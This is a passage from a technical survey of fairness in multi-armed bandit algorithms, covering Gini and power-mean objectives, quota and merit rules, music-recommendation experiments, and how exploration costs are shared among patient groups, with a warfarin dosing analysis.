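The generalised Gini index, the rank-weighted sum that Siddique and colleagues use, is another way to move from the sum to the minimum. Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest reward (w₁) gives the minimum. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi, Weng and Mannor applied the index to bandits in *Multi-objective Bandits* (2017), using costs instead of rewards and giving the largest cost the most weight. Their algorithm adjusts the mix of arms by gradient descent and reserves some pulls for exploration. Its regret per round is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic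 factors, and they tested it on synthetic data and on controlling an electric battery.

Weighting by rank solves the problem near zero, because the slope in any one reward never exceeds w₁. Negative rewards also cause no difficulty. But the index violates the independence of unconcerned recipients. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the rewards (0, 1, 8) have a value of 2.5 and rank above (0, 2, 5), which have a value of 2.25. If the first recipient has 3 instead of 0 in both cases, the values become 4.5 and 4.75, and the order reverses.

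The best division under the index can also change abruptly as the weights change. For workers A and B, suppose the lower total has weight 1 and the higher total has weight w. If w is above 1/2, the best division gives A all 300 jobs. If w is below 1/2, it equalises the totals at 80. At exactly 1/2, every division in which B's total is no higher than A's is equally good. The index is linear in the totals as long as their order stays the same, so a compromise between these two extremes is never strictly better than both. A power mean is more suitable for someone who wants B to get some work but less than half of the earnings.

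### Different choices for different users

The best mix of songs for a streaming service to play depends on who is listening, so a policy must assign a mix to every possible description of a user. There are far too many such policies to compare directly.

Do, Dohmatob and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Concave Rewards, and an Application to Fair Ranking*, avoid this search. Once the gradient has fixed the recipients' weights, the best policy for the weighted reward picks the best arm for each user separately, so the learner can run any standard bandit algorithm that uses user features and give it the current weights as additional features. They prove that the learner's regret per round is at most the algorithm's own plus a term of order 1/√T. For objectives with kinks, such as the Gini index, they use a smooth approximation that becomes more exact over time and, unlike Agrawal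 and Devanur's, doesn't require knowing the horizon in advance.

They tested the approach against MOLinCB, an algorithm that Mehrotra, Xue and Lalmas developed in 2020 for music recommendation at Spotify. MOLinCB extends the 2017 gradient method to user features and maximises a generalised Gini index, but it had no regret guarantee. Spotify's 2023 patent, *Systems and methods for selecting content using a multiple objective, multi-arm bandit*, describes a similar score that combines listener measures, such as clicks and streams, with the diversity of the music and the promotion of particular items.

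The "recipients" here are therefore metrics, not people. Balancing clicks against promotion may be good for business, but it doesn't make the service fair to listeners or musicians. The metrics also have to be on a common scale, because the Gini index depends on which of them is lowest.

Spotify's data are not public, so Do and colleagues recreated the simulated part of the 2020 experiments, with 50 arms, 5 or 20 metrics and 100 repetitions. One of their algorithms, FW-SquareCB, performed about as well as MOLinCB, and both converged after about 100 rounds. Another, FW-LinUCB, did better the less it explored, as expected when the random noise in each reward is only about a tenth of its mean. The comparison shows that a method with a guarantee can match one without, but the noise was too low to show which would learn better from listeners whose responses are noisy.

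### Sharing attention among musicians

Their second experiment concerns fairness to people, or at least to artists who need an audience. The service shows each user a ranked list of ten artists, and users are more likely to look at the top of the list. The reward vector has one entry for each artist's exposure, meaning how often users see the artist, and one for user satisfaction. The main objective is

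average user satisfaction − β · (Gini inequality of the artists' exposure),

where a larger β favours equality. In each round, the algorithm estimates how much the user will like each artist, adds a bonus for artists with little exposure so far, and shows the ten with the highest scores. Apart from updating the estimates, this takes little more than a sort.

The data came from the music site Last.fm, which recorded how often 1,892 users listened to 17,632 artists. Do and colleagues kept the 50 most active users and the 50 most popular artists, and simulated likes from the listening counts. They compared their algorithm, FW-LinUCBRank, with three others:

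| Algorithm | How it treats artists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCBRank | Ignores fairness | Lower value of the objective |
| Unbiased-LinUCBRank | Shrinks the exploration bonus of artists with high exposure | High value for about 10,000 rounds, then a decline |
| FairLearn | Guarantees each artist a minimum share | Much lower user satisfaction at the same inequality |
| FW-LinUCBRank | Maximises the objective directly | Highest value, and equal exposure at little cost to users |

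Unbiased-LinUCBRank declines because it helps neglected artists only through the exploration bonus, which shrinks as the estimates improve. A gradient weight continues to help them for as long as the inequality lasts.

The comparison with FairLearn after five million rounds is more informative than the objective values, because only FW-LinUCBRank tries to maximise the objective. But FairLearn was designed to choose one arm at a time, so Do and colleagues had to adapt it to rankings. The simulated likes also fit the linear model that the algorithms assume, and real listeners' likes may not. With about 1,900 users and 2,500 artists, FW-LinUCBRank again gave users more satisfaction at every level of inequality after a million rounds, although the algorithms may not have converged by then.

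Equal exposure also differs from equal reward, because under it an artist whom few people like gets as many views as a popular one but fewer plays. Do and colleagues also tried replacing the Gini term in the objective with the sum of the square roots of the exposures, which is the p = 1/2 case. FW-LinUCBRank again reached the highest value.

### From fixed objectives to tests on real users

Later work on recommendations has mostly changed the problem rather than improved the regret bounds. *Mostra* (Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) orders songs with a neural network instead of a bandit, and lets Spotify trade off listener satisfaction, discovery, artist exposure and promotion. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), tested online on two platforms that each had over 160 million monthly users, learns the weights on the objectives, so nobody has to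 choose them by hand. This also means that a neglected group gets a larger weight only if that improves the platform's measure of success.

*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a bandit that chooses the balance between music and podcasts. In a test on real users, it raised the rate at which they played the podcasts they saw by 36.6%, and the rate for all content by 3.93%, compared with a balance based on each user's previous 90 days. Those are gains for listeners and the platform. The bandit doesn't maximise a concave function of anyone's totals, and the results don't show how evenly the additional plays were spread among podcasters.

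## 2016 to 2025: rules on how often each option is chosen

A platform can also maximize the total reward under a rule that limits how unevenly it shares out jobs. Researchers have proposed several such rules since 2016. Some tie a worker's share of jobs to their mean reward, while others guarantee everyone a minimum number of jobs or minimum earnings. When the mean rewards are known, many of these rules give the same division as a power mean with a suitable exponent, but the two approaches respond differently when the mean rewards change.

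### Never favouring a worse arm

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) wrote *Fairness in Learning* with decisions such as lending in mind. Each arm is a group of applicants, a pull grants a loan to someone from that group, and the reward is the lender's payoff. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy never gives one arm a higher chance of selection than another unless the first arm's mean reward is strictly higher.

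A lender who knows the means can obey this rule at no cost by always choosing the best group. The cost arises during learning. UCB breaks the rule whenever its bonus for uncertainty leads it to pick a worse arm over a better one. Joseph and colleagues' FairBandits algorithm avoids this as follows:

1. For each arm, compute a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains its mean.
2. Find the arm whose interval reaches highest, and every arm connected to it by a chain of overlapping intervals.
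3. Choose among these arms with equal probability and drop all others for good.

Suppose three arms have intervals of 0.7 to 0.9, 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.4 to 0.6. The first arm is almost certainly better than the third, but the second could be as good as either. The second must therefore have the same chance of selection as each of the others, so all three chances are equal.

The algorithm needs many jobs before it acts on the ratings. For workers A and B, with means of 0.8 and 0.4, and δ = 5%, the intervals typically separate after about 400 jobs. If there are only 300 jobs, the platform assigns every one by coin toss.

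The summed regret is of order √(k³T log(Tk/δ)), about k times UCB's. Joseph and colleagues prove that any policy obeying the rule can need on the order of k³ rounds before its regret per round starts to shrink. In their proof, the arms' means lie about 1/(3k) apart, and each arm has a one in four chance of having the same mean as the next. Telling two neighbours apart takes on the order of k² pulls of each. Until then the policy must pull all k arms equally, which takes on the order of k³ rounds, or a million rounds for 100 arms, ignoring constants.

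Information about individual applicants can greatly increase the number of rounds needed. If the payoff depends linearly on an applicant's features, this number grows only polynomially with the number of features. But it can grow exponentially if applicants repay exactly when they meet every condition on some unknown list.

The rule applies to chances in each round, not to results. Having two equally good workers take turns breaks the rule, because in each round one has a 100% chance of being chosen and the other has none. Tossing a coin for each job obeys it, although the workers may end up with unequal numbers of jobs.

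In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) consider workers whose relative quality depends on the type of job. They require the rule to hold in every round for every possible type of job, including rare ones. When rewards depend linearly on the job's features, this requirement makes the lowest achievable regret grow like log² T instead of log T. For T = 10,000, that is about 85 instead of 9, ignoring constants.

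Zhang and Wang also study false ratings. An attacker who changes the ratings by a small total amount can cause unfair choices in a number of rounds proportional to T, while regret stays of the same order. Favouring one of two nearly equal workers barely reduces the platform's total reward, so a platform that monitors only that total would miss the attack. Their robust algorithm requires stronger evidence before favouring any worker. If attackers can change the ratings by at most C in total, the algorithm's regret is of order log² T + C in the linear case, which is the best possible.

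### Choosing an arm as often as it is likely to be best

Joseph and colleagues' rule allows a group that is only slightly better to get every opportunity. It also allows a coin toss between a good group and a much worse one. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object to both. Under their alternative, calibrated fairness, an arm's chance of selection equals the probability that its reward would be the highest if every arm produced one in that round.

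In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher mean, 1 against 0.8, but the second would give the higher reward in 40% of rounds, so it gets 40% of the pulls. If A and B receive ratings of only 0 or 1, A's rating is higher with probability 48% and the two tie with probability 44%. Splitting the ties equally gives A 70% of the jobs.

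Calibrated fairness requires only a judgement about which reward is higher, so the rewards don't need a common unit. It also depends on how much the rewards vary. If A always earned exactly 0.8 and B exactly 0.4, B would get no jobs, although the means are the same as before. This dependence on variation makes sense if each pull considers a new applicant from a group, because the weaker group sometimes has the better applicant. It is harder to defend for two individual workers, because B gets more work for being unpredictable.

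For rewards of 0 or 1, Liu and colleagues use a variant of Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that draws a plausible mean for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. After an initial period of equal exploration, their variant uses each drawn mean to simulate a reward and pulls the arm with the highest simulated reward. These simulated rewards keep varying even as the means become clear, so weaker arms still get their share, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling settles on the best arm.

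Liu and colleagues measure success by fairness regret, which adds up how far each arm's chance of selection falls below the correct chance in each round. Their bound on this regret is of order (kT)^(2/3), up to logarithms. If the error in each round after exploration is ε, exploration adds about k²/ε² to the regret and the later rounds add about εT. These two terms balance when ε is about k^(2/3)/T^(1/3). They also show that arms with similar reward distributions get similar chances of selection throughout.

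### Pulls in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, let the platform decide how strongly shares should respond to quality. The platform chooses a merit function f, which is positive and increases with an arm's mean reward. The fair chance of selection for arm i is then

f(μ_i) / (f(μ_1) + … + f(μ_k)).

On a website that promotes music, an ordinary bandit algorithm soon shows only the album with the highest click rate, even if others are almost as good.

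Their UCB-style algorithm picks the set of means, among those plausible given the results so far, under which the fair policy would yield the most reward. It then draws an arm with that policy's probabilities. Finding this set is a difficult optimisation problem, which a version based on Thompson sampling avoids by drawing one plausible set of means and using the fair policy for it. For both algorithms, the reward lost compared with the fair policy is of order √(kT), up to logarithms.

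When the arms are the recipients, the best division of pulls under an L^p objective follows this rule, with merit f(μ) = μ^(p/(1−p)). Merit is μ² at p = 2/3 and μ at p = 1/2. At p = 0 it is the same for every arm, and below 0 it falls as the mean rises, reaching 1/μ under max-min. Wang and colleagues define merit as increasing with the mean, so only values of p between 0 and 1 fit their definition.

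Joseph and colleagues' rule divides the exponents at nearly the same point. When the platform knows the means and fills each job by lottery, the best shares obey the rule for any p from 0 to 1 but violate it for negative p. Max-min gives B 200 of the 300 jobs and A 100, even though A has the higher mean, which the rule forbids.

This conflict arises partly because the reward measures different things. In lending, it measures the applicant's value to the lender, while the applicant benefits from the loan itself. In the L^p examples with workers, it measures what the worker gains. If every job were worth the same to every worker, the fairness objective would apply to the number of jobs, and every exponent below 1 would favour equal numbers. Max-min gives B extra jobs only because B gains less from each one. Someone who treats ratings as evidence of who deserves the work has good reason to reject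 that, but may not if they treat ratings as income.

The same allocation can also score well under an L^p objective and badly under a merit rule. Suppose the platform gives A exactly two of every three jobs on a fixed schedule. This division maximizes the L^p objective at p = 1/2. Wang and colleagues, however, calculate fairness regret by comparing each worker's chance of getting the job in each round with the fair chances, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and adding up the absolute differences. The schedule has a fairness regret of 267 after 300 jobs, although both workers got exactly their share. A lottery with the fair chances has no fairness regret, even if B happens to get only 85 jobs instead of 100.

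High exponents also seem hard to learn when measured by fairness regret. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order (L/γ)·√(kT), up to logarithms, where γ is the lowest possible merit and L limits how fast merit changes with the mean. They also show that fairness regret can grow in proportion to T if γ can be close to zero or L can be very large. When p is between 0 and 1, the merit function μ^(p/(1−p)) falls to zero as the mean does, so the platform needs to know that no worker's mean is too low. If all means lie between 0.4 and 1, L/γ is 2.5 at p = 1/2 but about 34,000 at p = 0.9.

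At p = 0.9, workers with means of 0.80 and 0.75 should get about 64% and 36% of the jobs, so a small error in the estimated means changes the shares a lot. But splitting the jobs equally lowers the power mean by only about 0.4%. For a platform that cares about the workers' totals, the task is therefore easier than the bound on fairness regret implies.

Merit is harder to define when the platform chooses several workers at once and sees only the team's result. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, a 2026 paper, bases merit on the Shapley value, which averages what a worker adds to different teams. To learn these values, the platform must sometimes try smaller teams. A biased choice would look less unfair in those rounds because fewer places are available, so the paper scales up their fairness regret.

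### Guaranteed jobs and guaranteed earnings

A quota ignores merit. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, guarantee each arm i a fraction r_i of the pulls, and require this to hold at the end of every round, apart from rounding. Their Fair-Learn algorithm works with any bandit policy:

1. Before each round, compute how far each arm is behind its quota.
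2. If any arm is behind by more than a chosen tolerance, pull the one that is furthest behind.
3. Otherwise, let the bandit policy choose.

If UCB is the policy and regret is measured against the best policy that meets the quotas, summed regret eventually stops growing. UCB alone would pull a weaker arm only on the order of log T times. In the long run the quota requires far more pulls than that, so learning adds no further regret. If A and B each have a quota of one third, the bound on summed regret is about 1.7 once there are more than about 1,050 jobs.

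The quota itself still reduces the total reward. Giving B 100 of 300 jobs lowers the total by 40 compared with giving all 300 to A, and this loss grows in proportion to T. Chen and colleagues point out that a quota need not reduce the total when there are different types of job and each arm is best at some of them, as long as each arm's quota is no larger than the share of jobs at which it is best.

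A quota for a group also doesn't determine who in the group benefits. Patil and colleagues describe an advertising algorithm that would show an advert mostly to men because that earns more. A quota ensures that women see it too, but doesn't ensure that the algorithm treats similar women alike. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) also distinguishes protecting arms from protecting individuals.

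The same number of jobs can bring workers very different earnings. Sinha (2023), in *BANDITQ*, therefore guarantees each protected arm i an average reward of at least λ_i per round, and compares this to a minimum wage. The guarantees are feasible if

λ_1/μ_1 + … + λ_k/μ_k ≤ 1,

because arm i needs a share λ_i/μ_i of the pulls. If A and B should each earn at least 40 from 300 jobs, A needs 50 jobs and B needs 100, and the platform can give the other 150 to A. The highest guarantee it can offer both is 80, which is the max-min solution. Raising the guarantee from 0 to 80 takes the division from the one that maximises the sum to max-min. With two workers, every L^p division for p up to 1 lies on this path. A guarantee of 60, for example, gives the same division as Nash welfare.

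The means are unknown, however, so BanditQ records a debt to each protected arm. With full feedback, it does the following in each round:

1. Draw an arm using the current probabilities.
2. Add λ_i to each protected arm's debt and subtract the arm's reward times its probability of selection. If the result is negative, set the debt to zero.
3. Multiply each arm's reward by its debt plus √T, and let a standard learning algorithm adjust the probabilities to maximise these weighted rewards.

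The debts play the same role as the weights in the gradient method for concave objectives. Because the weights keep changing, the standard algorithm must work against an adversary, even though the original rewards are random. Debts cannot be negative, so a worker who earned well in the past builds up no credit that would let the platform neglect them for long afterwards.

Sinha proves that both the regret and the largest shortfall from a guarantee are at most of order T^(3/4), under full or bandit feedback. Per job, this bound shrinks slowly. For 10,000 jobs, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per job, while a guarantee of 40 from 300 jobs is only about 0.13 per job. The bound is therefore weak until the horizon is much longer.

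*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) describes later work with much better bounds. Regret can stay constant while the shortfall grows like √T, or the reverse. As with quotas, guaranteed arms need a fixed share of the pulls, so the platform learns about them without extra exploration.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues apply the guarantee to a worker's total earnings across all types of job. Suppose half of the 300 jobs are translations, for which A's mean is 0.8 and B's is 0.7, and half are design jobs, for which the means are 0.8 and 0.1. B's average is still 0.4. If the platform assigns jobs without regard to type, B needs 100 jobs to earn 40, which costs the platform 40. If B gets only translations, B needs about 57 jobs, which costs the platform less than 6. But this best plan gives B no design jobs, so following it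 no longer lets the platform learn about B's design skills. The paper shows that either the regret or the shortfall can still be limited to a power of log T, with the other of order √T.

For the original workers, a quota of one third each, the p = 1/2 objective and guaranteed earnings of 40 each all lead to 200 jobs for A and 100 for B. The results differ if B's mean changes and A's stays at 0.8:

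| B's mean | Quota of one third each | Objective with p = 1/2 | At least 40 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 and 100 | 296 and 4 | Impossible |
| 0.4 | 200 and 100 | 200 and 100 | 200 and 100 |
| 0.7 | 200 and 100 | 160 and 140 | 243 and 57 |
| 0.9 | 100 and 200 | 141 and 159 | 50 and 250 |

When B improves from 0.4 to 0.7, B gets more jobs under the objective, the same number under the quota, and fewer under the guarantee, where B now needs fewer jobs to earn 40. When B overtakes A, all the spare jobs move to B at once under the quota and the guarantee, while the division changes gradually under the objective.

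A quota is easy to explain and check, and a guarantee suits a platform that knows what its workers need to earn. But someone must choose the number for both before the means are known. If B's mean is only 0.01, B gets 100 jobs under the quota for a total of 1, and no division of the jobs can meet the guarantee. An objective adjusts to what is possible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone gets a particular amount.

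### A Tetris experiment

Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested how people react to quotas. They recruited 290 people online and analysed data from 282. Participants played a shared game of Tetris in pairs, aiming for the highest team score. In each of 30 turns, an algorithm chose which player would control the next seven pieces. It reserved some turns for each player in advance and assigned the rest using UCB, with the players' scores as rewards.

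The guaranteed share of turns was 25%, 33% or 50%, depending on the pair. At 50%, the players alternated, which is also what maximizing Nash welfare would produce. The analysis focused on the player in each pair who had done worse by the end.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker players' trust in the system | Higher at 33% than at 25% (p-value 0.037). At 50% it was also higher than at 25%, but not significantly (0.061) |
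| Perceived fairness across the three shares | No significant difference |
| Weaker and stronger players' ratings of fairness to themselves, at 25% | 3.97 and 4.82 out of 7, a significant difference |
| Team score | No significant difference, though the median was higher with more equal turns |

The evidence for an effect on trust is weak. Claure and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025 for the overall comparison of the three shares, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.045. They compared the weaker and stronger players' fairness ratings only after noticing a difference in the data. One participant found it understandable that the better player got more turns, but said this was also why it felt unfair.

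The team scores are more surprising, because giving the weaker player more turns should lower the total. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, and Claure and colleagues suggest that these players may have tried less hard. If so, a worker's mean reward depends on how much work they get, which contradicts the basic bandit model. A quota could then raise weaker workers' reward per turn and offset part of the loss it causes. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, since a player who started badly at 25% had fewer turns to recover.

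The experiment had no group without a quota because, in pilot games, ordinary UCB had divided the turns much as the 25% version did. Thirty turns are too few for UCB to favour one player strongly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the extreme inequality that UCB produces over a long horizon, or about people whose income depends on the turns they get.

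## 2018 to 2021: which groups bear the cost of exploration

Quotas and merit rules protect workers who want to be chosen, but some patients in a medical trial would rather not be. A hospital can only discover that a drug is inferior by giving it to someone, and the patients who take it may belong to a different group from those who benefit from the result. If older and younger patients respond to the drug in the same way, the hospital can learn about both groups by testing either one, so it can shift the burden from one to the other. An algorithm that minimises total regret also divides this burden between the groups, even though its objective doesn't specify how.

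### Two bridges

In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues asked whether one group's presence can harm another. In their example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges with unknown travel times. The majority, 95% of drivers, can only reach the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can only reach the bottom bridge and 5% can reach both. Only the drivers who can reach both have a choice, so they incur all the regret.

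When two options are nearly equal, UCB picks the one with less data, which is the bottom bridge if everyone uses the service and the top bridge if only the minority does. If the top bridge is slightly faster, the majority's presence therefore raises the minority's summed regret from a constant to order √T. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence lowers that regret by a similar amount. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get the better result in both cases.

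The harm in this example is small. In the proof, the bridges differ by only 1/√T, which is too little to detect reliably in T rounds. Over a million rounds, about 2,500 drivers have a choice and each loses at most 0.001, so their total loss is at most 2.5. The harm also nearly disappears if the features of the options vary a little at random from user to user, because that variation provides the information that exploration would otherwise have to collect. A policy can then choose whatever looks best at the time.

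Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, object that the example depends on a gap that shrinks as the horizon grows. With a fixed gap and a long enough horizon, the majority can only help the minority, because drivers without a choice keep supplying data on both bridges. Their argument covers only the long run, so it does not rule out harm in early rounds.

### Learning alone and learning together

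The opposite problem is free riding. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, show that someone who watches another person use UCB can keep their total regret below a constant, while anyone learning alone has regret of at least order log T. The free rider needs to see only which arms the other person pulls, not the rewards. Diners who rely on other people's restaurant reviews are in a similar position.

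Baek and Farias ask how a single decision maker who chooses for everyone should share the burden of exploration among groups. In their grouped bandit, one person arrives each round, and the probability that they belong to a given group is fixed. Each group has a known set of available arms, and an arm has the same mean reward for every group that can use it. A group's regret is the total shortfall in its members' rewards relative to the best arm available to them.

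The recipients are now the groups, and each group's reward is its gain from sharing data:

gain = (regret if the group learned alone − regret under the shared policy) / log T,

in the limit as T grows. Baek and Farias maximise the product of these gains, which is Nash's bargaining solution with learning alone as the outcome without a deal.

### A group with an extra drug

Suppose three drugs have mean rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. Group A can take only drugs 1 and 2, perhaps because drug 3 interacts with another medicine, while group B can take all three. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, ruling out a drug whose mean is Δ below a group's best takes about 2 log T/Δ² tests. Each test loses Δ in expected reward, so the total regret is about 2 log T/Δ, which is largest for drugs that are nearly as good as the best.

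Without pooled data, A has a regret of 4 log T from drug 1, while B has 2.86 log T from drug 1 and 10 log T from drug 2. If the hospital pools the data, B no longer needs to test drug 2, because A's patients already take it in nearly every round. Only drug 1 needs deliberate testing. Ruling it out for A takes 8 log T tests, which is more than enough to rule it out for B. Each test adds 0.5 to the regret if the patient is from A and 0.7 if the patient is from B.

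If B takes a share s of the tests, the gains are 4s for A and 12.86 − 5.6s for B. Their product keeps rising until s reaches 1, so under Nash bargaining B takes all the tests:

| Policy | Regret of A and B, divided by log T | Gains of A and B | Total regret, divided by log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4 and 12.86 | 0 and 0 | 16.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4 and 0 | 0 and 12.86 | 4 |
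| Nash bargaining | 0 and 5.6 | 4 and 7.26 | 5.6 |

Minimising total regret puts every test on A, whose best drug is worse than B's, and leaves A no better off than if it had learned alone. Baek and Farias prove more generally that if one group's best arm has a lower mean than every other group's best arm, that group gains nothing under any policy with the lowest possible total regret. Pulling a bad arm adds the least regret in this group because its best arm is closest to the bad one. For the same reason, this group needs the most evidence to tell the two arms apart. Total regret is therefore lowest when the group does exactly the testing it would have done alone.

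UCB with pooled data produces this division without considering groups. When drug 1's score rises above about 0.5, the next patient from A gets the drug, and the result lowers the score again. The score therefore almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which a patient from B would get the drug.

Baek and Farias call this outcome "arbitrarily unfair" because a gain of zero makes the product zero, its lowest possible value. A is no worse off than it would be alone, so the complaint is that B receives the entire benefit of cooperation.

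Sometimes no policy can help every group. Suppose drug 1 is better than drug 2, making it A's best drug, and B cannot take drug 2. B then learns about drug 1 from A without having to test it, but cannot help A, because A only needs to test drug 2. All groups can gain only if each one shares a suboptimal arm with another group.

### The fair policy and its price

The policy that Baek and Farias propose, PF-UCB, does the following in each round:

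1. Use the current estimates of the means to calculate what share of each bad arm's pulls every group should make under Nash bargaining.
2. List the arms that have the highest UCB score for at least one group.
3. If the arriving patient's group can use a listed arm and has not exceeded its share of that arm's pulls, pull it.
4. Otherwise, pull the available arm with the highest average so far.

UCB scores determine how much testing takes place, and the calculated shares determine who takes part. Baek and Farias prove that each group's regret, divided by log T, approaches its value under Nash bargaining. They also simulated a version of the example in which B cannot take drug 2. After 3,000 rounds, total regret was 4.7% higher than under UCB. The formulas give a long-run increase of about 10%.

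The price of fairness here applies to the groups' combined gain, which falls from 12.86 to 11.26 in the example with the extra drug, a price of 12%. Using the theorem of Bertsimas and colleagues, Baek and Farias prove that for G groups the price is at most

1 − r·(2√G − 1)/G,

where r is the smallest of the groups' best possible gains divided by the largest. For the example this gives 72%, far above the actual price.

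They also calculated the price for random problems. When each group could use each of ten arms with probability one half, the median price fell from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with fifty. The price was much higher when a single group had an extra arm and shared a different bad arm with each of the others. The median then rose from 33% to 52%, and with fifty groups one problem in twenty had a price above 92%. In these problems, Nash bargaining can require the best-placed group to do testing for all the others.

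### Warfarin

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can be dangerous. Baek and Farias used records of about 5,700 patients from nine countries, which include the dose that doctors eventually found by trial and error. The arms are a low dose (under 3 mg a day), a medium dose and a high dose (over 7 mg). The reward is 1 if the patient's correct dose lies in the chosen range and 0 otherwise. The policy uses each patient's age, weight, two genetic variants and whether they take the drug amiodarone, each reduced to two values.

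No policy actually treated these patients, even in simulation. Baek and Farias fitted a linear model to the data, treated it as the truth, and calculated each group's long-run regret from their formulas. They did this once with three racial groups, which they label A, B and C, and once with two age groups. The figures are again regret divided by log T:

| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash bargaining |
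|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

If each group explored alone, races B and C would have similar regret. The policy with the lowest total regret cuts B's regret by 93% but C's by only 10%. Nash bargaining cuts C's by 31%, and its total regret is just 1% higher than that policy's. C still bears about two thirds of the total and A bears none, because the Nash objective depends on how much each group's regret falls, not on how much remains.

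For the age groups, the fair policy changes less and raises total regret by 2%. Patients of different races can have identical features, so a test on one applies directly to the other, but patients from the two age groups never match exactly because age is a feature.

The small increase in total regret is encouraging, but the figures may not apply to a trial of realistic size. If the formulas were accurate for 5,700 patients, race C's 71.1 would mean about 615 fewer correct doses than with full knowledge, and 54.0 would mean about 467 fewer.

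### What counts as a group?

The decision maker has to define the groups beforehand, and the definition can change the result. In the version where B cannot take drug 2, Nash bargaining gives B about 26% of the tests of drug 1. If the hospital splits group A into two identical halves by date of birth, B's share falls below 1%, although nothing about the patients has changed. The baseline for each half is now what it would get by learning alone, so each half already gains by sharing tests with the other and needs less from B.

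The calculation also leaves out how many people are in each group. On its own, a group with 1% of the patients would have about the same summed regret in the long run as one with 99%, but spread over far fewer people. This is because Baek and Farias use the limit of regret divided by log T, and for very large T, log(T/100) is nearly the same as log T. The limit can be a poor guide to real trials. With 10,000 patients, the smaller group has 100 members, and log 100 is only half of log 10,000. The objective also doesn't account for which members of a group, such as the earliest patients, take the tests.

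*Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) also studies recommendations for people who belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 1,024 combinations, many with little data. Running a separate UCB policy for each combination eventually reveals what its members like, but may be slow for rare combinations. In simulations based on book and board-game ratings, methods that pooled data within the broader groups could do better when the combinations had similar tastes to those groups, and did worse when they did not. Pooling can mislead in this model because tastes differ between groups, whereas Baek and Farias assume that an arm has the same mean reward for everyone who can use it.

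### Is learning alone the right fallback?

In the example with the extra drug, B takes all the tests because it would do so badly alone. Most of that loss would come from drug 2, which A's patients take for their own benefit. We could argue that B owes A nothing for information that A produces without any loss to itself. B's fallback regret would then be 2.86 log T instead of 12.86 log T, and its share of the tests would fall from 100% to 26%. As with a worker's earlier earnings, the result depends on a starting point that Nash's theory does not specify.

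A single hospital that treats everyone has no reason to separate the data, so learning alone is also hypothetical there. It is more realistic for separate organisations that can refuse to cooperate. *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025) proposes a policy for that case. Participants share only what they are willing to share, and none has a higher regret bound than it would by running UCB alone. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) addresses free riding between participants who meet repeatedly. Its mechanism makes exploring worthwhile for each participant if the others also explore, using only access to information as the incentive, without payments.

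### Protecting the worst-off group

A max-min objective could apply to either gains or regret. In the example with the extra drug, maximising the smaller gain gives the same result as Nash bargaining, because A's gain is the smaller one even when B takes every test. If the objective is instead to minimise the larger regret, B takes 42% of the tests and each group has a regret of 2.33 log T.

Equalising regret can leave a group worse off than if it had learned alone, because it ignores how much regret each group would have had on its own. Suppose B cannot take drug 2 and drug 3 has a mean of 0.9. Minimising the larger regret gives each group a regret of 2.57 log T, but B would have had only 2.22 log T alone. When all groups can gain from learning together, Nash bargaining never leaves a group worse off than learning alone.

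A compromise is to compare each group's gain with the most it could gain without leaving another group worse off than it would be alone. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses this idea, which Kalai and Smorodinsky introduced in 1975, to train prediction models for several groups. In the example with the extra drug, this would give B 70% of the tests and each group 70% of its largest possible gain.

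Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, aim to minimise the largest regret of any group and prove results for finite horizons, which Baek and Farias had left open. In their model, every group pulls an arm in every round. Their Col-UCB policy tracks which arms could still be best for some group and spreads their testing across groups, while limiting the regret any group should incur in a round. In the worst case, the largest regret is within a factor of order log² T of the lowest that any policy can guarantee.

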